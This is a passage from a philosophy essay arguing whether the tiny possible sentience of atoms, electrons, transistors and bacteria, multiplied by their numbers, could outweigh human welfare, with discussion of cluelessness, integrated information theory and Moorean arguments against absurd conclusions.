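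The result for transistors depends on how the rule handles risk, the subject of a chapter in Steuwer's *One by one* (2020). Suppose each transistor has a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling as much as a human. If we multiply each transistor's complaint by that chance, it is too weak to compete with a serious human complaint. But the same method has terrible results for people. Suppose we can either save one person from certain death or spare a hundred million people a one-in-a-million risk of death each. Without our help, about a hundred of the larger group will die, but each of their complaints is only a millionth as strong as the one person's, so we would have to save the one. If we instead judge complaints by the harm that actually results, the hundred deaths count in full, but so does the agony of 10²² transistors if they turn out to be sentient. Only the small chance that they are sentient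 is then left to weigh against their numbers.

*Separate people have independent value* raises the more basic objection that someone who refuses to move from what is good for each individual to what is good overall is refusing to care about more than one person at a time. A view that adds up similar harms can partly answer this, because it counts a hundred deaths as worse than one. It still implies that when one person's agony is at stake, the pain of a trillion transistors gives us no more reason to act than the pain of one transistor. Someone who doubts that transistors feel anything can easily accept this, but someone who is sure that each of them does will find it much harder.

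## Whether anything could be done for simple systems

The replies so far are attempts to shrink the total. A sceptic about helping can accept a total of any size, because people can only choose between actions. If nobody can recognise an action that would make things better for atoms, nobody has a reason to choose one action over another for their sake.

Most atoms are too far away for anyone to affect. Suppose each atom has 10⁻⁶⁹ of a person's expected welfare at stake, so that the 10⁸⁰ atoms of the observable universe outweigh humanity ten to one. Helping all 10⁵⁰ atoms on Earth would still do only 10⁻¹⁹ times as much good as helping one person. For decisions, *N* therefore has to be the number of systems an action can affect. Counting only the Earth's atoms gives a higher break-even value of 10⁻⁴⁰, though many people's credences would still put atoms well above that value.

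### Pair annihilation

Gottlieb and Fischer grant that people affect electrons constantly, since everything anyone does changes the paths of countless particles. But changing a particle's path may not affect its welfare. As a clearer case, they consider pair annihilation, in which an electron meets a positron, its antimatter counterpart, and both vanish, leaving two photons. Physicists produce such collisions in accelerators. Hospitals also produce them in PET scans, which work by detecting the photons, and the tracer for one typical scan destroys about three trillion electrons.

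Annihilation may happen too fast for an electron to feel anything. Gottlieb and Fischer therefore treat it as the electron's death and apply a common theory that death is bad for someone if it deprives them of a good future and good if it spares them a bad one.

They see three problems with this. Epicureans deny that death is good or bad for the one who dies. Electrons also might not be fundamental, and people may have no way of affecting the welfare of whatever is fundamental. The most serious problem is that nobody knows whether an electron's future would have been good or bad, and therefore whether destroying it in a PET scan harms or benefits it.

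The example is harder still because photons also have experience if every fundamental particle does. Annihilation then replaces two subjects with two others, and we would have to know how a photon's existence compares with an electron's.

### What eels have that electrons lack

Gottlieb and Fischer think the obstacle to helping an electron is that nobody knows what would please or pain it. They don't think the nature of welfare is an obstacle, because if pleasure is good for people, it is good for anything that can feel it, including an electron. People can't imagine being a bat, but they still know that cutting off its wings without painkillers would hurt it.

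Electrons move away from other electrons and towards protons. If eels behaved like that, a biologist could reasonably infer that they disliked being near each other, because eels have nervous systems and evolution explains why an animal would come to dislike what harms it. Electrons have no nervous systems and did not evolve, so we can't infer what they like from the same movements.

Gottlieb and Fischer think we would be much better placed to judge what helps or harms a plant, if plants are conscious. The same seems true of bacteria, which swim towards sugar and away from some poisons because ancestors that did so left more descendants. This behaviour suggests what would be better for a bacterium, if anything would, but not whether its life is good on balance. The sceptic's reply is therefore weaker for bacteria than for atoms. But it still matters how many bacteria we can affect. A person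 carries about 4 × 10¹³ bacteria, and if each has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a billionth of a human's welfare, it would take all the bacteria in 25,000 people to match one human's expected welfare.

Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens so far away that no signal could ever reach them. We could care about such aliens, but they would make no difference to our decisions. The comparison is too reassuring, because we can't do anything to the aliens, whereas we may be doing electrons enormous good or harm. Roelofs and Kuske call this result "disquieting" and suggest that all people can do is carry on and occasionally remind themselves of the feeling that may be all around them.

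### An even chance and a slight tilt

The sceptic's reply depends on benefit being exactly as likely as harm. Suppose an action affects every atom on Earth, and each atom has 10⁻³⁵ of a person's expected welfare at stake, for a total of 10¹⁵ human equivalents. The action helps all the atoms with probability *q* and otherwise harms them by the same amount.

**Expected gain = 10¹⁵ × q − 10¹⁵ × (1 − q) = 10¹⁵ × (2q − 1)**

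| Chance of benefit (q) | Expected gain in human equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.500001 | 2 billion |
| 0.499999 | −2 billion |

If an action has exactly a one-half chance of helping atoms rather than harming them, its expected value is zero however many atoms there are. If that chance differs from one half by even one in a million, the action is as important as helping two billion people.

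An expected gain of zero also leaves room for a large actual gain or loss. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, don't cancel out. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. For 10⁵⁰ atoms, that would be about 10²⁵ atoms' worth, or a negligible ten-billionth of a person. But electrons are all alike, so what is bad for one in a given situation is presumably bad for all of them. The effects would then be either all good or all bad, with equal probability, and the total gain or loss would be 10¹⁵ human equivalents.

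Greaves argues that in some cases we should treat an act's unforeseeable good and bad effects as equally likely. Helping an old lady across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but leaving her at the kerb is just as likely to do so. These remote effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice. Similarly, waving an arm to the left seems as likely to be better for electrons as waving it to the right.

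She contrasts this with cases where there are real reasons on both sides but no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, which probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. No sensible principle requires a credence of exactly one half just because the arguments are inconclusive. Someone might instead have a range of credences, say from 0.4999 to 0.5001. In the example with atoms, the expected gain could then be anywhere from minus 200 billion to plus 200 billion human equivalents.

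Greaves considers a rule that permits any action unless some alternative is better on every credence in the range. This rule would let people keep helping humans. But since all actions move electrons, it might also permit actions that are plainly worse for humans, so the sceptic couldn't say that electrons make no difference to which actions are permitted.

### Stopping too soon

Tomasik gave the sceptic's reply himself in 2006 but later decided it was too quick. In his Reducing Suffering essay, he argues that a little more reflection might reveal that happiness and suffering in physics aren't perfectly balanced. He suspects people of "motivated stopping", or ending an inquiry early for fear of where it might lead, because they don't want to find out that they should spend their lives helping atoms instead of animals.

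He guesses that further thought might show that processes in the Sun are more painful than those in asteroids, or that diffuse stars contain more suffering than dense ones. He also suggests that energy may be more painful than matter, in which case people should slow down nuclear fission. He admits that the task seems almost absurd at present. The opposite of each guess is just as easy to propose, which is some support for giving the two even chances.

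The charge of motivated stopping is a fair warning, but a bad motive for ending an inquiry isn't evidence that there was more to find. There may still be an undiscovered reason to favour one action over another, and that possibility is a reason to keep thinking. But if further thought is as likely to favour the Sun as the asteroids, the chance that any particular action helps is still one half today.

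Tomasik's other answer doesn't depend on new discoveries. Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness already has a reason to prevent both when they are equally likely. Suppose an electron's future is equally likely to contain one unit of pleasure or one unit of pain, and pain counts double. Annihilating the electron would either lose a good worth 1 or prevent an evil worth 2, for an average gain of half a unit.

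This works only for actions that change how much experience there is. If an action is equally likely to turn a unit of pleasure into a unit of pain or the reverse, the change in value is -3 or +3, which again averages to zero. It may also be impossible for anyone to change the amount of experience in physics. Tomasik wonders whether sentience corresponds to energy, which physical processes conserve. If so, when an electron and a positron annihilate, their sentience would move to the photons they produce.

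### Research as the first duty

If people might learn what is good for electrons, they seem obliged to try, because there are so many electrons. In the example with Earth's atoms, a research programme with a one-in-ten-million chance of finding a way to help them all would have an expected value of 100 million human equivalents. Panpsychism would then have a radical consequence after all, because physicists and philosophers would have a claim on money that now goes to hospitals.

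Gottlieb and Fischer reply that this argument depends on something like a maximising decision theory, on which people should pursue the highest expected value however unlikely success is. They think that the chance of progress is vanishingly small, because nobody has any idea how to begin, and that a chance this small creates no duty.

That is a good reply for anyone who ignores very small probabilities, but such a person may already have had grounds for ignoring atoms. A sceptic who accepts all five premises of the original argument has agreed to act on expected welfare, so they can't dismiss the research merely because it will probably fail. They would have to argue that its chance of success is too low even given the numbers involved. In the example, the chance would have to be below one in 100,000 for the research to be worth less than helping all of humanity, and below 10⁻¹⁵ for it to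 be worth less than helping one person.

Research looks more feasible for small organisms. Grilo (2025), in *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, asks readers to imagine being certain that only soil animals and microorganisms are sentient. Even then, he would prioritize research over changing land use. In the comments, Henry Howard objected that the questions seem unanswerable and that he wouldn't know where to begin even if he had a billion dollars.

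Grilo suggested recording how much time each species spends eating, mating, being ill or being eaten. Howard answered that even with all this data, nobody would know how a worm's suffering compares with a person's. Grilo agreed that this comparison should come first. He knows of no intervention that robustly increases welfare and isn't confident that this will change, but he thinks people should try much harder before giving up. He also gives even a Planck-sized volume of empty space some probability of sentience, but researchers could hardly record activities like these for it.

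### Wagers on the other side

Thinking about suffering in simple systems, and especially trying to raise concern about it, could also do harm. Vinding suggests that it might increase extreme suffering in the future by distracting people from more important problems, or by leading them to dismiss everyone who works on suffering as absurd. He doesn't claim that it will, but argues that anyone who takes one speculative possibility seriously should take the opposing ones seriously too.

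He makes the same point about Pascal's original wager, in which a small chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. But belief might also slightly raise the chance that future people create infinitely many universes containing tormented copies of the believer. Once we consider such possibilities, it is no longer clear which way to bet.

A counter-wager has to involve enough welfare to balance the original wager. Vinding thinks that futures with astronomical numbers of tormented beings easily outweigh the risk of suffering in simple systems, partly because that risk is more speculative. Someone who gives atoms enough weight could disagree, but would find it harder to dismiss a counter-wager about atoms themselves, such as the worry that publicity will lead people to create more suffering matter, because the numbers are then just as large on both sides.

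Tomasik agrees that such wagers are brittle, because a small discovery can reverse which action looks best. In the calculation above, a change of two in a million turned a gain of two billion human equivalents into an equal loss. A more extreme example is a sufficiently violent collision that might shift empty space into a lower energy state, if it isn't already in its lowest one. The shift would spread at nearly the speed of light and alter physics on an immense scale, but it would also destroy almost everything people value, and Tomasik notes that the new state might contain even more suffering. He advises against policies whose merits depend on delicate assumptions about sentience or physics, and would leave most such questions to people's far-future descendants.

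### Programs and their rewards

Designed systems seem easier to help, because a programmer can inspect a program and change its reward. The problem of electrons also doesn't automatically apply to them. According to *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?*, the panpsychism that philosophers now defend has almost no implications for whether AI systems are conscious. A program could have feelings of its own or none, whatever the particles in its processor feel.

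Nobody knows what a reward would feel like to a program, if it felt like anything. In the pole-balancing task the reward's sign was arbitrary, but in other tasks it affects behaviour. Suppose the simulated mouse gets the same reward at every step and can end its run at any time for a reward of 0. Once trained, it will leave immediately if each step brings −1 and stay if each step brings +1. This is a little like an eel's avoidance, but produced by training instead of evolution.

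Whether the mouse stays or leaves is still weak evidence of feeling. With the discount factor of 0.9, staying for ever at −1 a step is worth −10, so a programmer could keep the mouse in place by attaching a reward of −20 to leaving. An observer who saw only its behaviour might then think it was content. By the standard that Roelofs and Kuske apply to brains, a robot that weighs its battery level against exploring a room would be more informative than the mouse, because it trades one drive off against another.

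Thermostats and transistors offer much less. When a thermostat in a cold room turns on the heater, it could be in distress or enjoying its work, and its target temperature is only the one somebody chose. Roelofs and Kuske quote the philosopher Simon James on a similar difficulty with a china vase. People call a chip in the vase damage because of their own views about what a vase should be like, but from a more detached point of view it has only changed state. Engineers can let a high voltage stand for either 1 or 0 and build computers that do the same calculations, so we can't tell from a transistor's function which state would be better for it.

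The sceptic's reply therefore works about as well for improving the lives of transistors as for improving those of electrons. But people decide how many transistors to make, and someone who gives extra weight to suffering can have a view about that number without knowing what a transistor feels. Suppose each of the world's 10²² transistors has a trillionth of a human's welfare at stake and is equally likely to have a good or a bad existence, and that suffering counts double. Their existence is then, on average, as bad as the loss of all the welfare at stake for five billion people, and making fewer chips would reduce that expected harm.

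## When an absurd implication refutes its premises

If the calculation about chips is right, people have a reason to make fewer chips for the sake of the transistors, even if this leaves the humans and animals the chips would have helped somewhat worse off. Some readers will take this as a discovery about ethics, and others as proof that the calculation is wrong.

Both groups can agree that the five premises together (P) imply the conclusion that simple systems come before all humans and animals (Q). Someone who accepts P can infer Q (modus ponens), and someone who denies Q can infer that P is false (modus tollens). Both inferences are valid, because "if P then Q" rules out only P being true while Q is false. In a draft of their review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong could therefore argue that certain principles would demote humanity without saying whether to keep those principles. To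 choose between the two inferences, people have to compare the evidence for P with the evidence against Q.

### Ninety per cent sure of five premises

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises and treats them as independent. Their credence that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. (If the premises weren't independent, it could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.) The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises taken together, so they should be at least 59 per cent sure of Q. If they were 95 per cent sure that Q was false before they noticed the connection, they can't keep both that opinion and their confidence in the premises.

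One way to reconcile them is to remove the impossible combination and rescale the rest:

1. Before the person noticed the connection, the combination of P true and Q false had a probability of 0.59 × 0.95, or 0.56.
2. The argument shows that this combination is impossible, which leaves 0.44.
3. P and Q are both true with a probability of 0.59 × 0.05, or 0.03. As a share of 0.44, that is about 7 per cent.
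4. P and Q are both false with a probability of 0.41 × 0.95, or 0.39. As a share of 0.44, that is about 89 per cent.

The table gives the results for different starting points.

| Confidence that Q is false, before | Confidence that Q is false, after | All five premises true, after | Any one premise true, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 42% | 86% |
| 80% | 62% | 22% | 81% |
| 95% | 89% | 7% | 77% |

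People who agree completely about the premises can therefore disagree about whether to accept the conclusion, because they differed at the start in how confident they were that it is false.

The last column shows why a reductio doesn't identify which premises are false. Someone in the bottom row can reasonably be almost sure that at least one premise is false and still think each premise, taken alone, is probably true. McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, describes four friends who each work out how to split a restaurant bill. Three get $18.62 and one gets $16.27. Even without finding a mistake, we can justifiably conclude that the fourth friend probably made one.

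How far credence in each premise falls depends on how well supported that premise was to begin with. If four premises had started at 99 per cent and the fifth at 60, the credence in all five together would have been almost the same, 58 per cent. But someone certain that Q is false would lower their credence in the weak premise to 6 per cent and in each of the others only to 98. Two critics who find the conclusion equally absurd can therefore reject different premises.

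The calculation also assumes that the person has separate evidence against Q. If they find it absurd to put atoms first only because they think atoms feel nothing, they are denying the first premise again and can't count this twice. To check, they can suppose that atoms do feel something and ask whether the conclusion still seems absurd.

### The grid and the brain

Integrated information theory has led to a real dispute of this kind. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), Aaronson applied the theory's measure of integration, Φ, to a simple calculation. The calculation takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at a series of points. With two numbers, *a* and *b*, the results could be *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, so changing either input changes both outputs. With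 a longer list, every output still depends on every input, and the system cannot be split into two parts that have little to do with each other.

DVD players use calculations like this to correct errors. Aaronson worked out that Φ for one version would equal half the information in the system. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. He added that large networks of logic gates could have a similarly high Φ even if each gate had only about three connections.

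Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created the theory, sent Aaronson a 14-page reply. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious and volunteered an even simpler example, a flat square grid of gates. The grid's Φ grows only with the square root of the number of gates, so a hundred times as many gates gives ten times the Φ, but a large enough grid would still have a higher Φ than a brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* reports that the theory's advocates haven't questioned the mathematics. Both sides therefore accept that if the theory is true, a grid can be more conscious than a person.

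Aaronson held fixed the claim that humans are more conscious than DVD players. He argued, and repeated in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), that nobody has an independent instrument for measuring consciousness, so clear cases are almost the only check on a theory. He imagined a new thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice. Everyone would conclude the thermometer was faulty, however impressive the theory behind it, because boiling water and ice are part of what people mean by hot and cold. He thinks a theory of consciousness has to get the clear cases right before anyone uses it to decide whether fetuses, fish or AI are conscious.

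Tononi started from features of experience that he considers essential, such as its unity, and worked out what a physical system would need in order to have them. He also relied on evidence from brains, including experiments described by Tononi and Koch (2015) in which researchers stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse. The response was widespread and complex in conscious people but stayed local or became uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, as the theory predicts. Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, adds that the theory offers a simple and elegant link between consciousness and the physical world. Tononi argued that intuitions about grids shouldn't outweigh such support, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth.

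Aaronson accused Tononi of using intuition only when it helped him. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Because its parts are poorly connected to one another, the theory gives it a low Φ, which Tononi counted as a success. But the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that the rest of the brain has no access to. If common sense can rule this out, Aaronson argued, it can also rule out a conscious grid. Virgil Griffith defended the theory by appealing to its axioms. Aaronson replied in *Integrated Information Theory* that the dispute was about whether people may test those axioms against their earlier intuitions.

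One reader answered on Tononi's behalf that the theory has to explain only where "our" consciousness is, the kind that people can report. That is a fair defence of the test, but it limits what the test can show. A rival theory could give the same results for every brain examined so far, imply that grids are not conscious, and still pass. Tononi and Koch compare applying the theory to machines with predicting black holes, which physicists inferred from general relativity before anyone had observed one. But nobody knows how to look for experience in a grid the way astronomers could look for black holes.

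The best objection to Aaronson came from another reader, Adam McKenty. Suppose people could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They might infer that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no plug. Likewise, each of us observes consciousness directly only in ourselves, so our confidence that grids aren't conscious may rest on superficial differences. Aaronson replied that the clear cases concern the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This makes his test usable, but a being might feel a great deal without showing it. McKenty's point is a reason to be less certain that grids feel nothing, but not a reason to believe that they feel more than people do.

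Aaronson objected mainly to that comparison. He wrote that it would be fine if the theory made such systems only slightly conscious. Even a highly conscious grid might not matter much. A reader suggested asking Tononi whether he would rather see someone destroy a grid or a living human cerebellum. Another reader pointed out that, on Tononi's account, a grid would experience only empty space, not pain, so people whose concern is suffering could accept the theory and still ignore grids.

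### When to trust a sense of absurdity

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered doubts about the external world by holding up his hands. He reasoned that if there were no external world, he would have no hands, but he did have hands, so there was an external world. He was surer of his hands than of his opponents' premises, and he didn't say which premise was wrong. Philosophers call this kind of argument Moorean.

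McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, argues that confidence alone can't justify such a reply, because wishful thinkers are confident too. He lists five indirect signs of which claim has better support:

- how confident people are in each claim
- whether people without philosophical training hold the surprising view
- how much else people would have to stop believing
- which claim fits better with clear examples of knowledge
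- whether something other than its truth could explain why people hold the common-sense belief.

McPherson thinks these signs favour Moore's argument about his hands but make Moorean arguments much less promising in ethics. In the 2014 paper, he considers someone who answers the case for vegetarianism by saying that it obviously isn't wrong to drink a glass of milk. For this reply to work, the evidence that drinking milk isn't wrong would have to be significantly stronger than the evidence for the vegetarian's premises. If it were only slightly stronger, the milk drinker should suspend judgement. McPherson also imagines a society in which racial and sexual inequality is common sense. He strongly doubts that its members could reasonably keep their views after understanding the best arguments against them.

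In *Ethical Mooreanism*, Fuqua (2021) defends the method by arguing that some moral claims have better support than the combined premises of the sceptical arguments against them. The claim that torturing children for fun is wrong is a plausible example, more so than the claim about milk.

The belief that people matter more than atoms does well on the first three of McPherson's signs. Almost everyone is confident of it, hardly anyone untrained in philosophy gives atoms priority, and giving it up would overturn most of our priorities. The fourth sign helps little because nobody has a clear example of knowing how much an atom matters. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the belief has a debunking explanation, which would explain why people hold it regardless of its truth.

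One possibility is that people respond poorly to differences in number. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average offers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Someone with this weakness might not notice how much 10⁸⁰ tiny harms add up to.

But a large number alone doesn't make a conclusion seem absurd. Hardly anyone would find it absurd to help 10⁸⁰ suffering people rather than 10¹⁰. The absurdity comes from what atoms are like, or from multiplying an unimaginably small weight by an unimaginably large number. If it comes from the multiplication, we shouldn't put much trust in people's feeling that the conclusion is absurd, or in their feeling that each atom deserves a weight of at least 10⁻⁷⁰, because they can't picture either number.

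Another possible debunking explanation, that atoms are too small to see, accounts for at most part of people's lack of pity for them. People find it easier to sympathise with what they can see, but they feel no pity for mountains either.

The history of moral exclusion, which Tomasik cites in favour of including atoms, is a more serious reason for doubt. How far it should lower our confidence depends on which exclusions we count. People were wrong nearly every time if we count only slaves, women and animals, but many exclusions are still accepted if we also count rivers, storms and dolls. If the record lowers someone's initial confidence that Q is false from 95 to 80 per cent, then by the table they should still think Q is probably false. If the record lowers it to 50 per cent, they should think Q is probably true.

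### Talking donkeys and drowning children

People can also find a theory incredible without objecting to its practical implications. David Lewis held that every possible world is as real as our own, a view known as modal realism. It implies that there are talking donkeys, though not in our world. Many philosophers responded with what Lewis called an incredulous stare. He replied that a stare isn't an argument. He admitted that the view conflicts with common sense but thought its theoretical benefits outweighed this conflict.

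Gottlieb and Fischer think panpsychists can say the same about electrons. They contrast the talking donkeys with Mark Heller's objection that modal realism makes it permissible to let a child drown when we could save them. If Heller is right, modal realism conflicts with one of our firmest moral judgements, which is a much stronger objection from common sense. (Fischer has argued elsewhere that Lewis can avoid this result.) Panpsychism may imply that electrons have moral standing, but Gottlieb and Fischer don't think it clearly requires anyone to act differently, so its conflict with common sense need not be severe.

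Their defence works only while nobody can tell what would help an electron. If anyone found even slight evidence about this, panpsychists who also accepted the other premises might have to neglect people for the sake of electrons, and they would face an objection more like Heller's.

### Three claims about atoms

The argument about numbers can lead to three claims: that atoms matter, that they matter more in total than everything else, and that people must act accordingly. The sense of absurdity counts more against some of these claims than against others.

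The claim that atoms matter a little, like the claim that talking donkeys exist somewhere, is strange, but someone could accept it and go on living exactly as before. Its strangeness is only weak evidence against it, and critics would do better to rely on evidence about what suffering requires, such as the biology of pain.

The claim that atoms matter most in total resembles the claim that a grid is more conscious than a brain, but Aaronson compared one system with one person, and people have clear opinions about such comparisons. Here no single atom outranks a person, and nobody has clear cases involving totals of 10⁸⁰. The conclusion may also seem less absurd to someone who supposes that every atom really is in pain, however faint, in which case its apparent absurdity comes partly from doubt about the first premise. Any absurdity that remains is some evidence against the weight given to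 each atom, or against adding the weights up, but not enough to settle the matter.

The claim that people must act on the total is much easier to reject. Suppose a doctor can either treat a child in severe pain or give up medicine to do research on the welfare of atoms. It is hard to believe that treating the child would be wrong, even if atoms feel something. This judgement is better supported than the judgement that drinking milk is permissible, which milk drinkers have an interest in believing. The doctor gains nothing by putting the child first, and nobody doubts that the child is suffering. The case for choosing the research needs all five premises and the assumption that the research could help. It seems reasonable to reject at least one of these rather than conclude that the doctor should leave the child in pain.

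People can reject the practical demand and still accept that atoms matter, or even that they matter most. Neither claim depends on the fifth premise, that people should act on expected welfare, so that premise is the most natural one to reject. Sebo instead accepts the rebugnant conclusion and relies mainly on practical facts to limit what it requires of people.

Someone who accepts the absurd conclusion might reply that even a 7 per cent chance that all five premises are true is enough, because so much is at stake. This would be a good reply if we doubted only the first four premises, since the doubt would reduce the expected total by a factor of only about 14, and there are more than enough atoms to make up for that. But the reply fails against someone who doubts the fifth premise, which implies that we should multiply a small chance by an enormous stake and act on the result. That person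 has no reason yet to accept the multiplication.
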